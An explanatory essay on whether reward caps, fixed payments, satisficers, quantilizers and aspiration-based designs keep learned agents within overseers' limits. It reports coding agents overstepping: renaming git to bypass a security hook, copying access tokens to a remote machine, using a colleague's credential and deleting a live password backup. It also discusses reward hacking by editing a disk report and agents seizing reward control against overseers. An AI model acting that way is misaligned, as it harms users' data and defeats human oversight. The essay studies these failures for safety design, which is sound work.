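# Reward caps and fixed payments as ways to keep learned agents within their overseers' requirements

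## What are reward caps and fixed payments, and what are they meant to prevent?

A reward cap is a level above which more output earns an agent no more reward. A fixed payment is a reward or wage that does not vary with measured output, though the agent may lose it for misconduct. Employers have long used both, as capped bonuses and salaries, and some AI safety researchers now propose similar arrangements for AI systems. Both address the worry that if every extra unit of output brings extra reward, an agent has a reason to produce more than anyone asked for, and to do it by means that nobody approved.

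Here, the overseer is the person or organisation that sets an agent's task and its limits, and judges the result. An agent oversteps when it does more than the overseer asked or uses means the overseer did not allow.

### Learning from reward

Many current AI systems learn part of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive scores. Training changes the system's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that for a language model, the situation is the text so far, the possible actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy is the model itself.

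The agent attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempt. Textbooks call the attempt an episode and the score a reward. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reward is always a single number, however complicated the task. When rewards arrive step by step, the agent's total is, in the simplest case, their sum. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that earns +1 for each empty can it collects, with no limit on how many cans count.

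*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe for training language models with rewards. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a verifier checks each answer or runs tests on it, and the training algorithm updates the model according to how the responses scored relative to one another. As the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, the update changes the probabilities of the tokens the model produced, so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. The reward is a number used to calculate this update, not something the model receives as an employee receives a wage.

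### Five ways to reward a clean-up

Suppose several people share a server whose disk is nearly full. The overseer tells an agent to free 100 GB by deleting temporary files. The server holds exactly 100 GB of them, and everything else on the disk belongs to somebody. The agent might stop at 60 GB, free the 100 GB, or delete 400 GB, including 300 GB of other people's data. Here is what each outcome earns under five schemes, with the points set so that freeing exactly 100 GB always earns 100.

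| Scheme | Rule | 60 GB | 100 GB | 400 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | one point per GB | 60 | 100 | 400 |
| Capped | one point per GB, up to 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Diminishing | ten times the square root of the GB freed | 77 | 100 | 200 |
| All-or-nothing | 100 points for at least 100 GB, otherwise none | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat | 100 points whatever happens | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Deleting 400 GB instead of 100 GB earns 300 more points under the linear scheme and 100 more under the diminishing one, so the diminishing scheme reduces the incentive for excess deletion but doesn't remove it. Under the other three schemes, the extra deletion earns nothing.

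A drawback of the flat scheme is that an agent that deletes no files also gets 100 points. And if the training algorithm learns by comparing attempts, as in the recipe above, it can't learn from identical scores. The all-or-nothing scheme is common for language models, since a verifier that checks an answer or runs a set of tests often returns only a pass or fail.

### Too much, and by the wrong means

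The agent that clears 400 GB oversteps by doing too much. An agent can also overstep in how it reaches the target, which the table does not show. Suppose the agent finds only 60 GB of temporary files. It could make up the missing 40 GB by deleting a colleague's archive, or by using an administrator's password to empty a folder it has no permission to touch. It could also edit the disk report to show 100 GB free, which is reward hacking, or obtaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In all of these cases the measured figure is exactly 100 GB, so every scheme in the table gives the same reward as it would for honest work.

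Sutton and Barto's advice on rewards makes this gap hard to avoid. They say a designer should use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This is good advice for chess, where the rules already limit the program to legal moves. On a shared server, however, rewarding only the result leaves the agent free to choose how to achieve it.

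A cap therefore removes the reward for going past 100 GB, but it can still reward forbidden means of reaching 100 GB. An agent stuck at 60 GB would gain 40 points by using them, or all 100 under the all-or-nothing scheme. Only the flat scheme removes both incentives, because it gives the same reward whether or not the agent finishes. The agent then loses nothing by doing too little, the opposite failure to overstepping.

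Both kinds of overstepping occur in current coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and change software with little supervision. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call this behaviour overeagerness, meaning that the model pursues the user's goal but goes further or acts more recklessly than a reasonable user would expect. They distinguish it from scheming, in which the model pursues some other goal. They collect cases from the developers' reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 gave the version-control tool git another name and so got past a security hook that blocked it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, instructed only to keep a job alive, copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job.

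Lim and Neo then tested three recent models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user from there, steering towards one of three situations. In one, the user only asks questions, so any change to the files is more than the user wanted. In another, the agent's login fails while a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. In the last, the file the agent needs to edit is read-only. The models used the colleague's credential in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, but rates of overreach across all three situations ranged from 1% to 94%. Each model had the highest rate in a different situation. Doing too much and using forbidden means therefore do not seem to go together, and a remedy for one may not affect the other. Most of the overreach was mild, with the three models averaging between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale.

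The closest case to the server example is in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers casually asked four coding products to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a set of live passwords. Three of the four products deleted the backup. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager when the request doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones. This definition covers both kinds of overstepping.

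A good part of this behaviour may come from agents guessing wrongly where the limits lie rather than from pursuing reward, and a cap does not correct a wrong guess. In the same experiments, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out what the agent had permission to do, and in 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed only that statement. The score may also fail to reveal the damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents altered unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases while still appearing to complete the task.

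Another category is plain accidents. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, a developer wanted a script to clear temporary files, and the agent wiped his home directory because its test and its clean-up step shared a variable name. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, an agent deleted about 55,550 files when only about 7,300 of them were due for deletion, because it had followed folder links from a test copy back into the live files. Both stories rest on the users' own accounts, and neither suggests that the agent stood to gain anything by deleting more.

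### Where an incentive can act

The table of schemes doesn't show what the points are for. They could be a training signal, a planning agent's objective, or a payment that somebody promises an agent after its training.

When points are used as a training signal, they act between attempts, determining which behaviour becomes more likely. The agent need not know that they exist. The points stop when training ends, but the agent continues to act on whatever habits or aims it developed during training.

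When the points are the agent's objective, the agent itself contains an explicit function that assigns a number to each outcome. It considers its options and picks the one with the highest number. The effect of a cap on such an agent is partly a mathematical question, which the theory of bounded objectives addresses.

When the points are a promised payment, the overseer is making an offer to an agent that already has preferences, and tries to make good behaviour the best way of satisfying them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes an offer of this type. Developers would guarantee a model a high reward after every task so long as they did not catch it undermining their control. The aim is to satiate the model, which means giving it so much of what it wants that wanting more no longer affects its choices, much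 as a well-fed person has no need to steal food. In one version, the developers would compute the training update that a full reward implies but never apply it to the model in use, so the reward would be purely a payment to that model.

A finding about one of these arrangements may not hold for another, and Metoyer (2026) gives a clear example in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. Metoyer's agents must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Each agent earns reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three artificial needs that grow over time. Because growth in the needs counts against the agent, the net reward from relief can never exceed 0.75 in one attempt. Metoyer then gave the agents a button that resets the needs to zero.

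As an objective, this is nearly harmless. On all 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earns more than 0.75 in total, so an ideal maximiser would press the button once or twice and then finish the task. Although the cap held, agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly failed to learn this policy or finish the task. They solved it in 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and their choices with the button stayed close to random. The calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch, but the agents without the button had the same limited view and usually succeeded. The experiment covered only toy worlds and one learning algorithm.

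Training can also have effects that nobody would predict from the reward alone. Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to a partly trained language model on maths prompts whose questions they had replaced with random tokens. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy never rose above 23%. They attribute the gains to the prompt drawing out abilities the model already had, which the random rewards sometimes strengthened. If random rewards can do this, the table above is a poor guide to what a model will learn from a capped or fixed reward.

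A promised payment works only on an agent that wants what is offered and believes the offer. The obvious candidate is a reward-seeking model, which chooses its actions according to what it believes the grader rewards. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI notes that such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or may pursue approval to protect something else, for instance to avoid modification. A guaranteed score gives the first kind of model what it wants, but is worthless to the second kind unless it brings the consequences that model wants. A model that training has left with no interest in scores would also have no reason to respond.

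### Nothing more to gain

All these proposals rest on the intuition that an agent with nothing more to gain has no reason to go further. Metoyer describes a common assumption that gaming a signal should not be worthwhile if the signal can yield only a fixed amount. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* applies the same idea to promises, reasoning that a model that is sure of the maximum score does not need to take unintended actions to get it.

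Once an agent reaches a reward cap, it has no reward-based reason to continue, but the cap doesn't give it a reason to stop. An agent that earns 100 points whether it frees 100 GB or 400 GB is indifferent between the two and may do either. A reason to stop has to come from something else, such as the misconduct clause in a fixed payment.

Suppose the agent picks the option with the most expected points, and that if it deletes other people's data, the overseer catches it with probability p and it loses all its points. Under the linear scheme, clearing 400 GB is worth 400 × (1 − p) expected points and stopping at 100 GB is worth 100, so the agent does better by overstepping unless p is above 75%. Under the diminishing scheme, the threshold is 50%. Under the capped, all-or-nothing and flat schemes, any chance of detection makes stopping the better choice.

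This strong result for caps depends on the server holding enough temporary files. If there are only 60 GB of them, an honest agent under the capped scheme earns 60 points, while one that takes the other 40 GB from a colleague expects 100 × (1 − p), which is more than 60 if p is below 40%. Under the all-or-nothing scheme, the honest agent earns nothing, so taking the colleague's files has the higher expected reward unless detection is certain.

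## Does a ceiling on reward stop a maximising agent from going too far?

Even when the server holds enough temporary files, the case for a cap depends on the honest plan being certain to work. Real plans sometimes fail, so an agent with a capped reward can still maximise its chance of getting the reward.

Suppose the agent's objective is worth 1 if it frees at least 100 GB and 0 otherwise. Plan A deletes the temporary files with the permissions the agent already has. It succeeds with probability 0.99, because another program occasionally locks a file. Plan B seizes administrator rights first, so it can override any lock, and succeeds with probability 0.9999. The agent picks plan B because its expected value is 0.9999, compared with 0.99 for plan A.

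Decision theorists call an objective of this kind a utility function, and they call it bounded if it has an upper limit. A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. When the only possible values are 0 and 1, expected utility is the probability of success, so the agent will prefer any plan that raises that probability, however slightly and by whatever means. Plan B still fails once in 10,000 attempts, so the agent might prefer a plan that also locked out the other users.

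The cap does limit how much the agent can gain. With a maximum reward of 1, if plan A works 99% of the time, no other plan can improve on its expected reward by more than 0.01. If the overseer catches plan B's seizure of administrator rights with probability p and then cancels the reward, plan B is worth 0.9999 × (1 − p), which falls below plan A's 0.99 once p passes about 1%. So with a cap, quite weak supervision is enough to deter the seizure, provided the honest plan is already reliable.

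A flat objective removes the pull towards plan B, but it leaves the agent indifferent between all plans, including wiping the disk.

### Charging for changes

The designer could also penalise the agent for each change it makes to the system. A plan that makes 1 change would then incur a smaller total penalty than a plan that makes 20.

| Charge per change | Plan A | Plan B | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
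| None | 0.9900 | 0.9999 | B |
| 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.9979 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.9890 | 0.9799 | A |

The agent switches from plan B to plan A when the charge per change reaches about 0.0005, the difference in success (0.0099) divided by the 19 extra changes. A designer who didn't know about plan B could still choose a safe charge. Since no plan can beat A by more than 0.01 before charges, any charge above 0.01 rules out every plan that makes more changes than A does. Without a cap, no fixed charge would rule out all such plans, because enough extra output could always outweigh the charge for the extra changes.

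Too high a penalty stops useful work, though. At 0.01 per change, a clean-up that needs 200 changes would incur a penalty of 2. The reward is only 1, so the agent would do nothing.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of somebody's passwords each count as one change. An agent could also make a single change, starting a script, and let the script make the other nineteen. Researchers have therefore proposed broader measures. One penalises an agent for making a safe state, such as the one it started in, unreachable, but keeping that state reachable is easier with more control over the surroundings. Another penalises an agent when its own power to make quick changes rises or falls. A capable agent might meet that condition by building a helper that holds the agent's power steady and pursues the original objective without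 restraint.

### Protecting the reward itself

So far the agent's objective has referred to the disk, but an agent may instead have to infer its objective from the rewards it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent of this kind in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They find that it can never tell from its observations whether a reward indicates something good in the world or is itself the thing to pursue.

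The agent on the server could explain its past rewards by the disk having 100 GB free or by the disk report showing 100 GB free. If the report has always been accurate, both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. It can find out which is right by editing the report and seeing whether the reward comes. If it does, the agent has learned that controlling the report is enough, and it has a reason to protect that control from anyone who might correct the figure or switch the agent off.

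The argument makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent: (1) it forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does; (2) it understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning more and acts on them; (3) it does not start out with a strong bias against the explanation that involves the report; (4) it loses little by testing the two explanations against each other; (5) if nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough actions available can probably do it; and (6) it can beat less capable opponents, including the people trying to keep control of its rewards, whenever winning is possible. In an article for the technology site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

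A cap does little to weaken this argument. If the agent can receive at most 1 each day, controlling the report lets it count on receiving 1 every day, and the people who could take that control away remain the main threat to its total. A short planning horizon does more, because an agent that cares only about the next few minutes would spend much of that time experimenting, so the assumption that it can run the test with little loss of reward fails. The assumption about bias may also fail, for instance in an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. For that agent, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "reward comes from a computer somewhere that records the wins".

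*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) cites an objection to this whole picture, which Turner makes separately: rewards modify a network during training but don't necessarily produce a network that tries to obtain reward. Similarly, a person can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse it because taking it would change what they care about. The usual reply is that an agent can't do some tasks well unless it seeks reward. For example, an agent dropped into an unfamiliar video game has to work out what earns points and then pursue them. That seems right for such tasks, but it doesn't establish that an agent that pursues points inside a game will also try to tamper with the machine that records them.

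Other researchers have described designs meant to give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes. In one, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. It could still falsify the observations that the function takes as input. To prevent this, the designers would have to supply an accurate model of the world in advance, and nobody has one for general tasks.

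### Agents that settle for enough

If maximising is the problem, an obvious remedy is an agent that does not maximise, such as a satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best one. With a level of 0.95, it would accept both plan A on the server and plan B, and might choose either.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent may not stay a satisficer. His example agent values each paperclip at 1 and has a target expected value of 9. It stops making paperclips once it is 90% sure it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it doesn't keep recounting them, as a maximiser with a bounded utility function might. To reach the target, though, it could either work out a complicated strategy or, if it can rewrite its own program, turn itself into a maximiser and leave the strategy to that. A maximiser always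 takes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, so it yields at least as many on average as a satisficer would. Armstrong allows an exception where others punish maximisers.

This shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, which is weaker than the claim in Armstrong's title. Several commenters pointed out that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not.

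One commenter then gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally the satisficer, with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and can refuse them to receive 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected total is 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9, and her expected total is exactly 9. Others replied that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy at the start would plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Such an agent still differs from a maximiser when several strategies meet the target, because it can choose among them on other grounds.

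Much of the remaining dispute was about definitions. Suppose a gamble has one chance in 10^100 of producing 10^101 paperclips. Its expected yield is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts it. An agent that maximises the expected value of a count capped at 9 rejects it, because the gamble almost always yields nothing. Many people mean this second agent when they say "satisficer", but it is the same capped maximiser that chose plan B. Armstrong ended up agreeing that his satisficer tends to become a maximiser and that the capped agent already is one, and he regarded the rest as a question of words.

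A satisficer can also do harm without changing itself. Another commenter pointed out that an easy way to meet a target is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit, and the helper may keep gathering them after the satisficer has met its target.

In 2017 Armstrong described an agent that has no immediate incentive to become a maximiser. It keeps its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r, and becoming a maximiser could push it out of that range. In his example, the agent sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and chooses one as its utility. If the range is a narrow band around 1/2, the agent can choose blindly. If the band is around 2/3, it has to take the larger number every time, since 2/3 is the highest average any policy can reach. So an upper bound restrains the agent only if it is well below what the agent could achieve. Where nothing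 is uncertain, the agent might still become a maximiser of a different quantity, which is 1 if its utility is inside the range and 0 if not. Armstrong thought the design odd and of no direct use.

### Power without maximising

Armstrong's 2011 argument depends on the agent being able to rewrite itself or build another. Turner and Tadepalli reach a related conclusion without that assumption. They ask how often, across many possible objectives, a given decision rule leads an agent to keep its options open, for instance by staying alive. They call this seeking power, because an agent with more options can bring about more outcomes.

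Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser survives in the four where a fruit is worth 10.

A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both reach that level, so it survives half the time. Its average chance of survival is two thirds, the same as the maximiser's, and it is never more likely to die than to live under any of the orders.

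The general result applies to retargetable decision rules. Suppose some objective leads the agent to a small set of outcomes, such as death. The rule is retargetable if swapping the values of the outcomes would lead the agent to a larger set instead. If there are always n distinct swaps that do this, then among all the reorderings of any objective, at least n times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove versions of this for maximisers, for agents that minimise utility, for satisficers, and for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, so lowering an agent's ambitions does not stop its decision rule from being retargetable.

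"Most" here means most reorderings, with each given the same weight, but nobody chooses an objective at random. An overseer who wants 100 GB freed has picked a very particular one, and the count doesn't show what that one will lead to. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build agents that seek power over the world. The results also don't apply to a rule that can't be retargeted, and are less worrying for one that can be retargeted only over immediate actions. They may not apply to a weak learning algorithm either, because it may be unable to reach the larger set at all. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an early deep-learning agent never found its way out of the first room, whatever the rewards were. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget, but they label as speculation the idea that this will lead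 to trained agents with power-seeking goals.

The theorem is also relevant to the flat objective, where the danger depends on whether the agent chooses at random among final outcomes or among individual actions. An agent that picks a final outcome at random and then steers towards it will usually end up in the larger set, while one that picks each action at random will mostly achieve nothing. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

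### Sampling from trusted behaviour

This theorem need not apply to a decision rule that uses something besides expected utility. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) uses a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as that of competent people. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of her work, motivates it with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

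Suppose the overseer has records of 1,000 clean-ups by experienced administrators, one of which destroyed a colleague's data, and nobody knows which one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks all 1,000 by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, keeps the best 100, and picks one of those at random. It repeats the harmful clean-up with probability 1 in 100 if that clean-up is among the 100, and never otherwise. A maximiser would always pick the top-ranked clean-up, so it would do harm every time if that was the harmful one.

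In general, a quantilizer keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution and scales up the probabilities so that they add to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm done by action a, and h is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, a risk of 1 in 1,000 rises to at most 1 in 100. This bound is useful because the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or be able to measure it, as long as trusted people rarely cause it. *When to use quantilization* reports that Taylor also proves that no other rule obtains more expected utility for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become.

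Lowering q improves performance but weakens the safety guarantee. At q = 1 the agent imitates the administrators. At q = 0.01 the risk in the example could reach 1 in 10, and at q = 0.001 the bound no longer limits the risk at all. If utilities are never negative, the quantilizer's average utility can't exceed 1/q times the administrators' average. It will also never find a plan that none of them would have used. One critic compared the quantilizer to a perfect optimiser that may use only log2(1/q) bits to specify its strategy, about 3.3 bits when q is 0.1, and dismissed the idea as one more way of restricting an AI's output. That seems harsh for routine work like clean-ups, where a plan from the best tenth of what administrators do may be good enough.

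Repetition weakens the guarantee. Over 100 independent jobs, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per job becomes an overall risk of about 10%, and a risk of 1 in 100 becomes about 63%. If the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the increases in probability can also multiply. Three steps at q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it was under the administrators, so the agent has to sample whole plans.

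The bound also holds only if harm can't be negative. If some of the trusted actions bring large benefits that the utility function doesn't measure, the quantilizer may discard those actions and do worse than the baseline by more than the factor 1/q suggests.

The base distribution may be the weakest point. In practice it would probably come from a model trained to imitate people. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model may have no clear prediction of what a person would do and spread its probability over many strange actions. The quantilizer then selects the best-scoring of these actions. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem includes quantilizers, but only with a base distribution that makes every available option equally likely, which is very different from one based on careful human work.

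### Aiming at a range

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues in *My lab’s small AI safety agenda* that powerful agents should not optimise anything, because nobody can define human welfare well enough for a powerful optimiser to pursue it safely. He considers avoiding optimisation necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm for such agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measured quantities. In their example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Buying more than ten would be a failure, and the agent gains nothing by finding the lowest price.

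On the server, the aspiration might be to free between 95 and 105 GB on average. The algorithm then goes roughly as follows:

1. For each situation and each action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals still within reach.
2. It picks a candidate action freely, by any criterion the designer likes.
3. If that action would take the expected total out of the range, it mixes in an action that pulls the other way, while keeping the free choice as probable as it can.
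4. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target for the next step, sometimes a narrower one, which it knows it can still meet.

If the free choice leads to 140 GB on average and the counteracting one to 60 GB, the agent can take the free choice with probability up to 0.5625, because 0.5625 × 140 + 0.4375 × 60 = 105. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total matches what the user asked for, provided the model of the environment is accurate and the aspiration is achievable at the start.

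This guarantee covers only the average. An agent that deletes 400 GB a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise also frees 100 GB on average, but it destroys 300 GB of other people's data each time it deletes anything. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest favouring actions that keep the variance of the total low.

The same weakness appears when the aspiration is a probability of success. Heitzig says that users should set it far enough below 100% to stop the agent from indirectly optimising the probability. A target between 0.98 and 0.995 would admit plan A and exclude plan B, which succeeds with probability 0.9999. But an agent that used plan B 99% of the time and did nothing otherwise would succeed with probability 0.9899, which is within the range. The user could prevent this by also requiring that the agent seize administrator rights with probability at most 0.001. The algorithm accepts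 such conditions, but someone has to think of the forbidden event beforehand.

To guard against dangers that nobody has thought of, Dima and colleagues rely on the free choice in step 2. The criteria they propose for it include staying close to a default policy learned from people, which resembles the quantilizer's reliance on trusted behaviour, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or wanted to. They advise against strictly minimising even these criteria, and instead use them to make worse actions less likely. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

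Readers of Heitzig's post doubted that maximising was the real problem. One argued that the problem is conflicting goals, since an agent that only wanted to make a billion paperclips might still get rid of humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig replied that he had yet to see a formal argument that a non-maximising agent would come to seek power just as readily. The theorem on retargetable rules provides part of such an argument, because it covers rules that depend only on expected utilities, including one that picks at random among all options within a range. It no longer applies once the agent also weighs how unpredictable it could make the future. So if aspiration-based agents are safer, the added criteria are probably the main reason, and the range mainly leaves room for them.

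Another reader objected that any coherent agent maximises something. Heitzig answered that one can always invent a function afterwards that scores 1 for whatever the agent did, but that this does not mean the agent chose by searching for a maximum.

The guarantee is hard to apply in practice because its proof assumes a finite set of situations, all fully visible to the agent, with known probabilities for every transition and no way to return to a situation after leaving it. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, but a real server has far too many to list. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single measured quantity suggest learning could replace the exact calculation, but the agent would then have to estimate what the guarantee assumes is known.

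## What does capping the reward change during training?

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents choose actions using an objective that their designers wrote down, but a language model trained with rewards may contain no such objective. A cap on the reward can therefore affect the model only by changing how training updates its behaviour.

### Eight attempts at one clean-up

A widely used algorithm for comparing several attempts at the same task is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives each attempt an advantage, which is positive if the reward beat the group's average and negative if it fell short. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give the formula:

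advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt scores well for freeing 400 GB but deletes other people's data in the process, the update reinforces the deletion along with the useful steps.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts on the server that holds exactly 100 GB of temporary files, freeing 60, 80, 100, 100, 120, 150, 200 and 400 GB. The table gives each attempt's reward minus the group's average, before the division, which changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. In the last column, the reward is 100 points minus one for each GB freed above or below 100, with a minimum of zero.

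| GB freed | Linear | Capped at 100 | Flat | Near 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −91.25 | −32.5 | 0 | +1.25 |
| 80 | −71.25 | −12.5 | 0 | +21.25 |
| 100 (two attempts) | −51.25 | +7.5 | 0 | +41.25 |
| 120 | −31.25 | +7.5 | 0 | +21.25 |
| 150 | −1.25 | +7.5 | 0 | −8.75 |
| 200 | +48.75 | +7.5 | 0 | −58.75 |
| 400 | +248.75 | +7.5 | 0 | −58.75 |
| *Average reward* | 151.25 | 92.5 | 100 | 58.75 |

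Under the linear reward, both attempts that did exactly what the overseer asked become less likely, because their reward of 100 is below the average of 151.25. Training reinforces only the attempts at 200 and 400 GB, and it reinforces the 400 GB attempt, the worse of the two, about five times as strongly.

The cap removes this pressure to overshoot, but it does not penalise overshooting. All six attempts at or above 100 GB get the same +7.5, and four of them deleted other people's data, so two thirds of the reinforcement goes to attempts that overstepped. Behaviour the agent already shows more often also gets reinforced more often, so an agent that starts out deleting too much may well keep doing so. Once every attempt reaches the cap, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing more from the reward, even if some attempts still delete 400 GB.

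Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small shortfall from the cap into a large negative advantage. Suppose seven attempts free 100 GB and one frees 99. The rewards differ by only one point, but the 99 GB attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, which discourages it more strongly than the −2.33 for the 60 GB attempt in the original group. If the server held only 99 GB of temporary files, training would be discouraging the honest attempt.

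The agent learns nothing from the flat reward. The reward for landing near 100 GB discourages overshooting, although the 120 GB attempt still gains here because the rest of its group did poorly. That attempt would lose out once most attempts landed closer to 100 GB. This reward requires the designer to know the right amount beforehand, and like a cap, it doesn't account for how the agent reached the result.

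### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Early deep reinforcement learning limited rewards for a different reason. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), researchers trained agents on seven video games and counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1. Because scores vary greatly between games, this clipping made it easier to use one learning rate for all of them. The researchers warned that it could hurt performance, since it removed the difference between large and small rewards.

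van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, describe what this distorted. Eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent then learns to collect rewards often, rather than to collect a large total, and sometimes plays in a qualitatively different way. A similar rule on the server would give one point per deleted file, whatever its size, and the agent would do best by deleting thousands of tiny files.

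Clipping didn't necessarily lower performance. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that many Atari games happen to suit an agent that collects many rewards regardless of their size. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned 57 games using PopArt, a method that automatically rescales the network's prediction targets. Its median score was 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without. A baseline agent without PopArt barely reached 60% with clipping and scored close to 0% without clipping. Later Atari agents mostly kept the full rewards and compressed the large values instead, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts.

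Clipping limits each reward but not the total, so a clipped agent still gains by carrying on for as long as it can.

### Aiming for a total

In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, Dumas (2023) tried to make a chosen total reward the agent's target, in an internship project that Jobst Heitzig supervised. The project started from Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much total reward will follow each action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. A maximiser can also count as a satisficer, so Dumas gave the new agent a stricter goal, an expected total of exactly the chosen amount.

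One version picks actions whose estimated value lies a fixed fraction λ of the way from the worst available to the best. However, λ is a poor predictor of the agent's total reward. In one small example the expected total is 20λ², so setting λ to one half yields 5 out of a maximum of 20.

Another version starts with a target and subtracts whatever the agent has earned so far. Suppose the target is 10. If the first step gives a reward of 15, the agent would need −5 from the rest of the task, which is impossible, so it finishes with 15. If the first step gives 1, the agent can earn the other 9 and finish with 10. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 12.5.

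Dumas's remedy was to rescale the target at each step to keep it achievable, much as the later algorithm by Dima and colleagues does. But this requires more accurate value estimates, because a maximiser only has to rank its actions correctly, while an agent aiming for 10 has to identify which actions are worth 10. The results were promising in bandit problems, where an action affects only the immediate reward, but in other problems training was too unstable for the method to replace ordinary Q-learning. The simple subtraction was more stable than the rescaling, mainly because the estimates were so inaccurate early in training.

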